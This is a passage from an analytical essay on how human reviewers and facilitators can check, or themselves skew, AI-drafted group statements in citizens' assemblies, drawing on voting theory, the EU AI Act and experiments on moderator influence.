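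Organisers could take a fair draft from an earlier process, delete the carer's exemption, and see whether the reviewer notices. They would also need to include drafts they know to be fair, to calculate a false-flag rate. Twenty planted drafts would be enough to tell apart the two reviewers in the table. The one who catches 40% would usually find between four and twelve, and the one who flags at random would rarely find more than four. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 50% would take more than twenty.

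Planted drafts belong in training or in a large batch. A facilitator with ten minutes to review four drafts can't spare a quarter of that time for a fake one, and a planted draft that reached the group by accident would do real damage. Reviewers should know that some drafts are planted, but not which ones.

*Limiting the workload* deals with divided attention and time pressure but not trust. In the second of Recchia's studies, people had 20 minutes for a single question and still became more confident in wrong answers. Few people in the second wave took longer when they were allowed to. Extra time is useful mainly if the reviewer has a specific task, such as reading contributions.

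For large consultations, the Department for Transport has reviewers read only a sample of the responses. In its example, a consultation receives 5,000 responses with 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. Under the department's assumptions, a reviewer who reads 120 responses at random can be about 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once. Sampling is much less reliable for views held by few people. A view that appears in 1% of responses has about a 30% chance of being missed. If only one person in a thousand raised a point, the reviewer would have just over a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. To find such a rare point, she would need another method, such as a list of the contributions that the draft reflects least.

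Finally, organisers could build in pauses. Waiting was one of the three obstacles in the 2021 experiment, but the main result covers all three together, so it provides little evidence about waiting alone. Requiring the reviewer to write down the best point against the draft during the pause seems more promising than a timer, because she could spend the timed wait on something else.

### Whether requiring human review can make things worse

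*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require a person to check an algorithm, and finds that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them. It also finds that the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, because officials can point to the human reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on a reviewer who never had a realistic chance of preventing it.

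The evidence on consultations shows signs of this. The Department for Transport's research on public attitudes found people generally satisfied with the level of human oversight, partly because officials would still write the final response. The Consult evaluation lists among its headline findings that reviewers left 73% of assignments unchanged. This treats reviewers' approval as evidence that the tool is good, although their role was to check whether it was.

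A weak check is better than none if the organisers would have used the AI mediator anyway. The first reviewer in the table misses six slanted drafts, but without her the group would see all ten, and removing her would not reduce the model's agenda power. If the organisers adopted the mediator only because a facilitator would check the drafts, the fair comparison is with the text that people would have written themselves, which may have had more or fewer than six slanted versions.

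Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence for public review before they start using it. For AI-drafted statements, this would mean measuring how often reviewers catch faulty drafts and how often they wrongly flag sound ones, then publishing the results before the first meeting. This would be hard for a town council with one facilitator, but a national assembly could do it, and smaller bodies could use its results if they had the same tool and similar instructions.

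### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much.

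Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers find faults. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A facilitator who may only comment on drafts might not have enough authority, since she can't override them.

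These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An AI mediator could only fall into the first group.

It is uncertain whether Annex III covers AI mediators. It covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A vote in a citizens' assembly is not an election or referendum, and the developer of an AI mediator would say the system is meant to find common ground, not to influence a result. The question is harder if a council puts an AI-drafted statement on a referendum ballot or sends it to every voter beforehand. Annex III also covers some AI used in alternative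 dispute resolution, but the Act's recitals limit this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties, which most deliberations don't have.

Even a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider might claim this exemption for a tool that merges duplicate questions. But a task that looks preparatory can still change what a group hears. The Finnish assembly's merged questions, for example, left out the ones that challenged the experts.

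## How the power to reject or edit can move the group's decision

A reviewer who spots every slanted draft can still move the group towards the result she prefers through what she rejects or edits. Political scientists have studied this kind of agenda power since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures and local referendums. Their formal models make it possible to calculate how far she could move the decision.

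Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, had American school budgets in mind. In some states, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents reject it, they get the *status quo*, which is whatever remains in force when a group adopts none of the options before it. Romer and Rosenthal call the person who writes the proposal the *agenda setter*. In their model, the setter wants the largest budget that will pass, and can often get more than the typical voter wants because nobody else can offer a rival proposal. The setter may sincerely believe that the community needs the service, as in their example of a school superintendent.

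### A road charge on a scale from £0 to £10

Suppose the town in the earlier example already charges drivers £8 a day and asks five residents what the charge should be. They want £2, £4, £5, £8 and £10. The resident in the middle, who wants £5, is the *median member*. Each resident prefers whichever option is closer to their own figure and votes honestly. The group votes on the options in pairs, including the current £8, and adopts the one that beats all the others. The reviewer has no vote, but she knows what each resident wants.

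When the group compares a lower charge with £8, everyone whose figure is below the halfway point prefers the lower charge. The halfway point between £4 and £8 is £6, so £4 wins by three votes to two. The halfway point between £1 and £8 is £4.50, so £1 gets only two votes. The median member switches sides at £2, because that member's figure, £5, is equally far from £2 and £8. A majority therefore prefers any charge between £2 and £8 to the status quo.

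If *m* is the median member's figure and *q* is the status quo, an option *x* beats the status quo when

|*x* − *m*| < |*q* − *m*|.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) describes the same rule as a reflection. The status quo loses to every point between itself and its mirror image across the median.

Suppose the AI mediator drafts three options, at £4, £5 and £6. If the residents see all three, £5 wins. If a reviewer who wants £1 can only reject drafts, she will reject £5 and £6, and £4 will then beat £8. If she can rewrite drafts, she can replace all three with £2.01, which also beats £8 by three votes to two. The residents then adopt a charge almost £3 below the £5 they would have chosen from the original drafts.

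A reviewer who wants a £9 charge rejects everything and keeps the charge at £8. The power to rewrite wouldn't get her a higher charge, because a majority would vote it down. Romer and Rosenthal similarly find that a setter who wants more spending can't improve on a status quo at or above the median voter's preferred level.

The group can undo both results if it can restore rejected drafts by majority vote. The residents who want £5, £8 and £10 would vote to restore the £5 draft over £4, and those who want £2, £4 and £5 would vote to restore it over £8.

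### When the AI mediator causes the slant

The AI mediator could instead draft only £6, £6.50 and £7, although three of the five residents want £5 or less. Without a reviewer, £6 wins. A reviewer who wants £5, like the median resident, can't improve the result by rejecting drafts, because £6 is already the one she prefers. Restoring drafts doesn't help either, since nobody wrote one at £5. If she may rewrite drafts, she can change £6 to £5, and £5 wins.

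The table shows the charge the residents adopt in each case. "Restore" means they can bring back any of the AI mediator's original drafts.

| AI drafts | Reviewer wants | Reject only | Rewrite | Reject, group can restore | Rewrite, group can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4, £5, £6 | £1 | £4 | £2.01 | £5 | £5 |
| £4, £5, £6 | £5 | £5 | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| £4, £5, £6 | £9 | £8 | £8 | £5 | £5 |
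| £6, £6.50, £7 | £1 | £6 | £2.01 | £6 | £4.01 |
| £6, £6.50, £7 | £5 | £6 | £5 | £6 | £5 |
| £6, £6.50, £7 | £9 | £8 | £8 | £6 | £6 |

A reviewer who can rewrite drafts can correct more slant than one who can only reject them, but can also introduce more. Only the power to rewrite lets a reviewer move the second group of residents to £5 or pull either group down to £2.01. The better power to grant therefore depends on what the reviewer wants, which organisers may not know.

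The last column shows a partial remedy. If the residents can restore the £6 draft, a rewritten draft has to beat £6 as well as £8, so it must be less than £1 away from £5. The reviewer who wants £1 can then get no lower than £4.01. On these assumptions, no reviewer can leave the median member worse off than the best original draft would have, but a well-meaning reviewer can still correct the drafts.

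### Why a bad status quo gives the reviewer more power

Romer and Rosenthal showed that a setter gains power as the status quo gets worse for the voters. If the current charge were £10, a majority would accept any charge between £0 and £10, so the reviewer who wants £1 could get it. If the current charge were £6, the lowest she could get would be £4.01.

They illustrate this with a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend. If the bridge is bad enough, they approve a budget that they would all rather cut. Likewise, a large majority for a group statement is weak evidence that members like its wording, because they may have disliked the alternative more.

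The bridge example also shows a limit of the £2-to-£8 calculation, which assumes that a charge £3 too low bothers a resident as much as one £3 too high. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Under this weaker assumption, the median member doesn't always have the deciding vote. In the bridge example, the deciding voter changes as the old bridge improves.

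Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test that compared school districts in Oregon. School boards there needed voters' approval to spend more than a limit linked to the district's 1916 budget. In many districts the limit was zero, so a no vote could leave the schools with no money. They predicted that districts with a zero limit would spend more than similar ones with a generous limit.

### What happens when members can amend drafts

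So far, the residents could only vote on the texts the reviewer sent them, but many groups can also amend a text. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, discuss the power to amend in the US Congress, where committees act as *gatekeepers* and decide whether a bill reaches the whole chamber. They credit Denzau and Mackay (1983) with the point that a gatekeeper who lets a bill through risks members amending it into something the gatekeeper likes less than the status quo.

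Members' right to amend drafts can make a reviewer block drafts she likes. Suppose the current charge is £8 and she wants £7. She can reject drafts but not edit them, and she receives drafts at £6, £6.50 and £7. If the residents can't amend, she passes only the £7 draft, which wins the vote against £8. If they can amend, they will change any draft to £5. She prefers £8 to £5 because it is closer to £7, so she rejects all three drafts. The charge stays at £8, although she and a majority of the residents would have preferred £7. Organisers who give members the right to amend should therefore also let them restore rejected drafts.

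The effect of a veto also depends on when the reviewer can use it. If the same reviewer could reject only the final text, she would accept anything above £6, and residents who foresaw this would settle on £6.01. The median member would like that less than £5 but more than £8. Shepsle and Weingast think a late veto explains much of a congressional committee's power, because members drop amendments that they expect the committee to block later. A reviewer who checks revised statements after a critique round would influence the group in a similar way, even if she never rejected a statement.

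### When majorities run in a circle

The options for a single charge can be ordered from lowest to highest, but a group statement usually covers several issues, and then there may be no option that beats all the others. Suppose three residents must decide how to spend the money from the road charge.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: more buses | B: cycle lanes | C: safer crossings |
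| 2 | B: cycle lanes | C: safer crossings | A: more buses |
| 3 | C: safer crossings | A: more buses | B: cycle lanes |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer draft A to draft B, residents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and residents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*. If the reviewer strikes C, A wins. If she strikes A, B wins, and if she strikes B, C wins. She can make any draft win with a single rejection, and each result will look like a clear majority decision. A reviewer with no preference also determines the winner if she strikes a draft because it is badly written.

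Restoring a struck option doesn't settle a cycle. If she strikes C, residents 2 and 3 will want it back, and restoring it brings back the cycle. The group needs a voting rule, chosen in advance, that can break the cycle. When three options form a cycle, the Schulze method used in the Habermas Machine picks the one whose single defeat was by the smallest margin. Here all the margins are the same, so even that rule gives a tie.

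McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered options that differ in at least two ways, such as the size of the charge and the hours when it applies. Unless the members' preferences balance in a very unusual way, somebody who controls the agenda can lead the group from any option to any other by a series of majority votes, even to one that every member likes less than the starting point. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to voters who judge an option by more than its distance from their ideal.

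Feld and colleagues give several reasons why few agenda setters could do this. The setter has to know everyone's preferences, and members have to vote for tiny improvements without thinking ahead. If the group votes on the status quo last, as is normal in British and American parliamentary procedure, the surviving proposal must beat the status quo to pass. The setter's best strategy is then to offer only her favourite among the options that would beat it. They also show that moving a group far from the centre of its members' preferences typically takes a very long agenda or proposals that jump wildly back and forth.

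A reviewer with four drafts has no such agenda, so McKelvey's theorem overstates what she could do. The small cycle above is a more realistic danger because she could exploit it with a single rejection. Ingham (2013) finds neither good theoretical reasons nor solid evidence for some theorists' hope that deliberation makes such cycles rarer. He also thinks voting paradoxes are more troubling for accounts of democracy that give ordinary citizens a limited role. On that view, cycles are a reason to leave the choice of drafts to the members.

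### Whether the assumptions fit a real group

The reviewer who rewrites a draft to £2.01 has to know that the median member wants £5. Suppose she thinks the figure could equally well be £4.50, £5 or £5.50. The lowest charge that would pass is then just above £1, £2 or £3. If she proposes £2.01, she has a one-in-three chance of ending up with £8, far from the £1 she wants. If she cares only about that distance, her best choice is £3.01, which passes in all three cases. In this example, uncertainty therefore raises the charge she proposes by about £1. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a related problem, in which the setter doesn't know who will vote.

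A biased reviewer could use the Habermas Machine's predicted ballots to work out how far she can shift the group's decision, which complicates the case for showing them to reviewers. Organisers could reduce this risk by showing her the predictions only after she has decided, or by giving them to the participants instead. A reviewer who can only reject drafts needs less information, because she just has to guess whether the draft she likes best would pass.

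The formal models also treat preferences as fixed, although people deliberate partly to change their minds. If discussion moved the median member from £5 to £6, a draft at £2.01 would lose to £8, because that member would now prefer £8 to anything below £4. This makes it riskier for a reviewer to manipulate drafts before the group has talked. But drafts can also change the discussion. If the reviewer strikes the only draft that mentions an exemption for carers, the residents may never consider one. The models leave out this effect, so they may understate the power of a reviewer who acts early.

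The status quo is often the hardest part to identify. A school district knows its fall-back budget because the law sets it, and in Romer and Rosenthal's model the setter can't change that budget. A citizens' assembly that advises a ministry can't be sure what will happen if its members reject every statement. The existing policy continues for now, but the ministry may later do something that none of them wants. For a statement meant only to express common ground, the alternative may be to publish nothing.

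Members may strongly dislike that alternative, especially after giving up several weekends. If so, they will accept a text they find mediocre, and the reviewer gains the same kind of power as the highway department with the bad bridge. Some procedures have no fall-back because they only ask members to rank the statements. A reviewer who leaves a single statement on such a ballot has decided the result, and the one who wants £1 could write £1. Organisers can prevent this by including "none of these" on the ballot and telling members what will happen if it wins.

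### Flagging drafts without removing them

Organisers can limit a reviewer to attaching warnings, which is the weakest of the five powers described earlier. In the first example, the reviewer who wants £1 could then criticise £5 and £6, but £5 would still win unless she changed somebody's mind. Changing one mind could be enough in a group this small, since £4 would win if she persuaded the median member to want less than £4.50. But she would have to make her case in front of the others, who could disagree with her.

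However, flagging leaves slanted drafts in front of the group. It also adds no new option to a menu of £6, £6.50 and £7, although the reviewer could point out that three residents want £5 or less and no draft reflects this. That warning is more useful if the group can ask for another draft.

### Requiring stated grounds for rejection

A rule could let the reviewer reject a draft only for specific faults, such as misstating a contribution or making a claim that no contribution supports. If £4 and £5 both reflect what residents wrote, she would have no grounds for striking £5. The rule works best when she must identify the sentence or contribution concerned, so that someone else can check her objection.

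Slant is harder to police this way because it includes what a draft emphasises. The experienced annotators in the news experiment often disagreed about loaded words, so a reviewer could sincerely find more slant in the drafts she dislikes. The grounds for a rewrite can be just as flexible. For example, she could defend a charge of £2.01 by citing the resident who wants £2.

A log of her reasons would help reveal a pattern. Suppose she rejects 12 drafts over several meetings, and 11 of them favour a higher charge. If a sound reviewer were equally likely to reject drafts on either side, at least 11 of the 12 rejected drafts would favour a higher charge only about 0.3% of the time. This pattern would justify asking a second person, ideally one with different views, to check the same drafts. It wouldn't prove she was biased, because the AI mediator's drafts might really be slanted towards higher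 charges.

### Letting the group restore rejected drafts

Of these three limits, restoration by vote protects the group most, because it works even against a determined and persuasive reviewer. In the examples on a line, it removes everything she gains by rejecting drafts. In practice, its protection depends on details that organisers could easily get wrong.

Whether a rejected draft can be restored depends partly on the required majority. In the first example, a two-thirds rule would prevent it from being restored because only three of the five residents prefer £5 to £4, but a simple majority rule would allow it. Organisers could set the threshold lower by letting two residents put a rejected draft back on the ballot, where it would still have to win.

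Members also need to know what the reviewer rejected. Showing them every rejected draft in full would undo much of the benefit of review, since they would have to read the slanted texts as well. A list that briefly describes each draft and gives the reason for its rejection seems a reasonable compromise for three or four drafts. It would be much less practical for the 60 candidates that the Habermas Machine discards.

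If a draft is restored after the reviewer rejects it, the reviewer should not be able to veto it again. In the US House of Representatives, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee that is blocking it. Shepsle and Weingast report that even when a petition gathered enough signatures, the bill almost never became law. They attribute this to the committee's later role in negotiating the final text with the Senate, which gave the committee another chance to block the bill.

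Restoration can't recover an option that nobody drafted. Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry", meaning that other people can't put forward alternatives. Organisers could remove that barrier by letting members add their own options. The residents who want £4 and £5 could then put £5 on the ballot together, whatever the AI mediator had drafted and the reviewer had rejected or edited. If members write privately and never meet, they would first need a way to find each other.

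## Evidence that facilitators and screeners steer outcomes

Formal models of agenda power show how far a reviewer could move a group, but not whether facilitators do this in practice. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on what facilitators say during a discussion.

### Moderators who took sides at Yale

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested whether a moderator's stated opinion changes how people vote. In autumn 2007, they let the 107 students on a politics course at Yale University decide their own coursework by majority vote. For written work, the options were three short papers, or one short paper and one eight-page paper. For exams, the options were a single final on the whole course, or a midterm and a final that each covered part of it. The results were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

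The students met in 24 groups of four to six. Each group discussed each question for 15 minutes with a graduate student as moderator, then voted by secret ballot. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned moderators to stay neutral or back one option. Moderators who took sides read three short scripted arguments, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads.

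| Share voting for the less popular option | Moderator neutral | Moderator backed the less popular option | Moderator backed the popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written work: one short and one long paper | 17% (7 of 41) | 37.5% (12 of 32) | 3% (1 of 34) |
| Exams: a single final | 6% (3 of 49) | 18.5% (5 of 27) | 0% (0 of 31) |

When moderators backed the long paper, its support was 20.5 percentage points higher than in the neutral groups. Backing the three short papers raised their support by 14 points, but it could have risen by at most 17, because 83% of votes in the neutral groups already went to short papers. In the exam vote, the popular option could gain at most six points. Because of these ceiling effects, the experiment can't show whether moderators are better at helping a minority view than a majority one.

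The 20.5-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 41 points. That interval is calculated as if the students voted independently, but people who have just argued with one another may vote alike. Accounting for this would probably widen the interval, and even a slight widening would make it include zero. However, the groups that heard arguments for the long paper initially favored it less than the neutral groups did, and adjusting for students' earlier preferences raised the estimate to 23 points.

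The experiment also combined an endorsement with an argument. Moderators offered their first argument as a tip from their own experience, and those who backed the long paper added that the professor would let students use the short paper as a draft for it. That is a good reason to choose the long paper, whoever mentions it. The professor had already given the whole class the information in the scripts, but a reminder may still have changed some votes. A reviewer who edits a draft can also add an argument or move one to the first line, but she doesn't usually tell the group which option she prefers. The effect of the argument alone would be more relevant to her, so it matters that Spada and Vreeland's design can't isolate it.

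The moderators didn't change the result. The class chose short papers by 87 votes to 20, and the long paper would have lost even if every group had voted like those that heard arguments for it. A 20-point shift would decide many closer votes, though, and Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators elsewhere have more influence, since theirs felt "paralyzed" by the script. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help set the city's budget, one of the two researchers saw moderators interrupt and shout at participants. Some moderators warned that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

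### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers randomly selected discussion leaders from public officials and civil society leaders. The leaders had no script, and some led more than one group. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

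This share matters less than how far it exceeds what chance would produce, because groups with different leaders will differ somewhat by luck. In a hypothetical study where 34 leaders ran 100 groups and had no influence at all, differences between leaders would still account for 33/99, or a third, of the variation on average. Humphreys and colleagues published a note on interpreting the statistic, along with a confidence interval for it. A leader can also change a result without pushing for anything, for example by ending the discussion early.

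Opinions moved towards what the leaders wanted, which is stronger evidence of steering. But the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the discussions, so some leaders may have adopted their groups' views. Spada and Vreeland think this is unlikely, because the leaders would have to be very influential and very easily influenced. The leaders were also prominent, and participants may have deferred to them more than they would to a hired facilitator.

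### What neutral facilitators still change

Organisers usually ask facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves, and this seems to remove much of the steering. Spada and Vreeland cite experiments by Farrar and colleagues (2009) that compared passive moderators with active ones, none of whom expressed a view. The groups' policy opinions showed no robust differences. Spada and Vreeland also found no differences between their own 12 moderators. They attribute this to the script, although with 24 groups they could have detected only large differences.

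Evidence from the Yale groups suggests that a facilitator with no preferred outcome can still shift a vote through the way she runs the discussion. Some of the groups had a rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the first vote, support for the long paper was about 17 points higher in these groups, almost as large an effect as a moderator arguing for it. Most people would call the rule fair, and it may have helped by giving the minority a hearing. The finding is fragile, because the rule had no clear effect on the exam vote.

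Neutral facilitators may also push groups towards agreement. Spada and Vreeland point out that laboratory discussions without moderators tend to make opinions more extreme, whereas Deliberative Polls, which use moderators, don't. One explanation they suggest is that professionals trained in conflict resolution prefer consensus. In an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues (2019), facilitation reduced polarisation among like-minded people, which fits this explanation. A reviewer who prefers consensus might delete a sentence that records a real dispute, even if she has no opinion on the road charge.

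Comparing human moderators with software could show how much of this influence comes from the person moderating. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* (Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 671 Finns discussed drug policy and fuel taxes in groups of about ten. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation. The researchers predict that opinions will change by the same amount in all three conditions, but the abstract reports no results.

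Even if the prediction is right, human moderators could still be steering their groups. If half of them moved their groups ten points one way and half moved theirs ten points the other way, the average would look the same as with no steering. A better test would be whether groups with human moderators differ more from one another than groups with automated moderation do. By contrast, any push from software that applies the same rules everywhere will affect every group in the same direction.

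### How organisers screened the public's principles for a chatbot

Participants can hear a moderator, but they rarely see how organisers screen written contributions. In one well-documented case from 2023, Claude's developer Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked the US public to propose principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements.

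After screening, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted. The organisers had decided in advance to remove statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. They rewrote statements where they could, for example by turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users. The main text doesn't include a count of the statements removed for each reason. Those counts matter because an "irrelevant" statement, unlike a duplicate, may contain an idea that nobody else raised.

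Deciding which statements were relevant took the most judgement. The organisers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because new principles couldn't give the chatbot that ability. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but some AI systems can now send emails, so a reviewer today might keep the statement. Because it was removed, readers also can't tell from the published principles whether the public wanted the AI to report illegal activity.

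The organisers then ranked the remaining statements by *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the corresponding probability for the other group. If 85% of each group agreed, the score would be 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225.

That statement would have narrowly missed the cutoff of 0.723. The organisers had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing principles and accepted the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted to reduce the risk of the training failing and to make the two sets comparable. Both aims were sensible, but this method made the number of ideas in a company document determine how many of the public's ideas were included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference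 point and list alternatives, such as keeping every statement and weighting it by its score.

Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. They combined a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one for help "in an honest manner" into a single request for information that is thoughtful, truthful and honest. The merged sentence seems faithful, but participants never voted on it because it was written after the vote. Merging also removes emphasis, because an idea that many people submitted appears only once, whereas Anthropic's own principles use the word "harmless" six times. The organisers thought repetition would give some ideas arbitrary extra weight, since participants hadn't seen everything already submitted.

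Huang and colleagues say these steps introduced "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that another team could reasonably have made differently. They disclosed the choices and published the data and code they used to create the principles, which is more than most organisers do. The project shows how much discretion screeners have, but we can't tell whether their preferences affected the result because no second team screened the same 1,127 statements.

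### Professionals who oversaw a discriminatory model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that measured the human overseers' preferences. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

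About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

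Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

They didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet this weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. The influence may vary by task. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in a trade publication, describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices of whom to interview mirrored biased recommendations.

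The professionals' own preferences, which they had stated before seeing any applicants, also affected their choices, and did so about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair model partly to follow their own preferences. On this evidence, the model's bias and the overseer's bias add together. If the same happens with drafts, a facilitator who favours the road charge will worsen a draft slanted towards it, and one who opposes the charge may improve the draft only because her bias points the other way.

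The comparison with reviewing drafts is imperfect because these participants had to pick strong performers, and nobody asked them to look for discrimination. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model, even if it was discriminatory. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A facilitator who has the group's contributions in front of her and clear instructions to look for slant might do better.

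### The missing experiment on edited drafts

None of these studies measures what happens when facilitators edit AI-drafted group statements. The Yale moderators spoke to their groups, the chatbot project screened statements written by people, and the professionals in Italy and Germany chose between individual applicants. The human mediators in the Habermas Machine study wrote their own statements instead of editing the machine's.

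Editing could have a larger effect than the 20.5 points at Yale. Students could hear their moderator taking sides and discount what she said, while residents may never learn that a facilitator moved the baker's objection to the last line. The effect could also be smaller, because an edited text lacks a nod or a tip from an older student, and the written contributions limit how far the facilitator can plausibly change it.

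Researchers could test this directly by asking many facilitators for their views on the road charge, then giving them all the same AI drafts and contributions to review. They would randomly assign each group to vote on either one facilitator's edited drafts or the unedited drafts. If groups with edited drafts tended to vote closer to their facilitator's position than groups with unedited drafts did, the difference would measure the steering.

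### Whether professional norms restrain facilitators

Professional facilitators could fairly object that much of this evidence concerns people who weren't trying to be neutral. The Yale moderators followed a script in which they took sides, and the leaders in São Tomé were officials and activists with views of their own. Professionals are trained, are expected to be impartial, and work in front of people who can complain.

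The best evidence for this objection comes from Tanzania. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how to use the revenues. Deliberation increased support for several measures, including independent oversight and limits on government borrowing. The researchers found no evidence that facilitators had influenced these results. Together with the experiments by Farrar and colleagues, this suggests that organisers can run discussions in which facilitators have little detectable effect on opinions.

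Finding no evidence of an effect is weaker than showing there was none, and neither result shows which restraint was responsible. Spada and Vreeland also cite a study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak (2008), in which neutral moderators made participants see the procedure as fairer. This shows that people value neutrality, but not how often facilitators achieve it.

Training and norms should carry over from leading a discussion to editing a draft, but visibility won't if the facilitator edits in private. Gaudeul's experiment gives a reason not to rely on experience alone. Of the professionals who took part, 44% had more than five years in their field, and those with AI advice knew whether their model might discriminate, yet the professionals' own preferences still affected whom they chose. They had no training as impartial facilitators, so the result doesn't show that such training fails.

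Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them and asking moderators about their preferences beforehand. They also suggest pairing moderators with opposing views when a moderator has a stake in the result. Asking about preferences is particularly easy in draft review. If the facilitator writes down her preferred charge before she opens the drafts, organisers can later check whether her edits lean towards it.

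Spada and Vreeland also suggest assigning moderators at random so that their biases may cancel out across groups. This helps little when one facilitator reviews the drafts for a whole assembly, because no other reviewer's preferences could offset hers.

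## Review by panels of participants

A panel lets several people with different preferences check the same draft. In the high street case, the organisers could ask seven of the fifty residents, instead of the facilitator, to read the four statements. Each panel member knows what she meant by her own paragraph, which no facilitator does. But the panel wrote only seven of the fifty paragraphs. If only one resident asked for an exemption for carers, there is a 14% chance that they are on the panel. For the other 43 paragraphs, the panel relies on its members making different mistakes and correcting one another.

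### How a panel could work

Organisers first have to choose the members. Asking for volunteers favours people with spare time and strong views. Drawing lots prevents that but can still leave out a minority. If 35 residents want to close the street and 15 don't, a random panel of seven has about a 31% chance of including fewer than two opponents. Drawing lots separately among supporters and opponents avoids this, and gives the panel some of the balance that advisory groups bring to Deliberative Polls.

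Members should then read alone before they talk. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), 432 people each wrote a note alone giving context for a political post, then chatted with a partner and agreed on a joint version. Experts gave the joint notes an average of 3.4 out of 10, against 2.9 for the individual ones, though part of that gain may come from having a second attempt. The gain was 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's party and only 0.16 when they did. Organisers who balance a panel by opinion therefore have a reason not to announce who holds which view, although neighbours may well guess anyway.

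Reading all fifty paragraphs takes about fifteen minutes, but members can divide them. If every paragraph goes to two members, each member reads about 14, or roughly 900 words. Reading these and the 500 words of drafts takes less than seven minutes, which fits into the ten minutes that weren't enough for the facilitator.

Each member then writes down any flags, naming the sentence at fault or the paragraph that the draft ignores. The panel discusses the flagged drafts only after members have written their flags. Finally, members vote privately on whether to pass a draft, ask for a new one or use any other power the organisers have granted.

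### How many flags should stop a draft

Suppose each of the seven reviewers has a catch rate of 40% and a false-flag rate of 5%, and they make their mistakes independently. If *r* is the chance that one reviewer flags a draft, the chance of at least *k* flags is

P(at least *k* flags) = Σ<sub>j = k to 7</sub> C(7, *j*) × *r*<sup>j</sup> × (1 − *r*)<sup>7−j</sup>.

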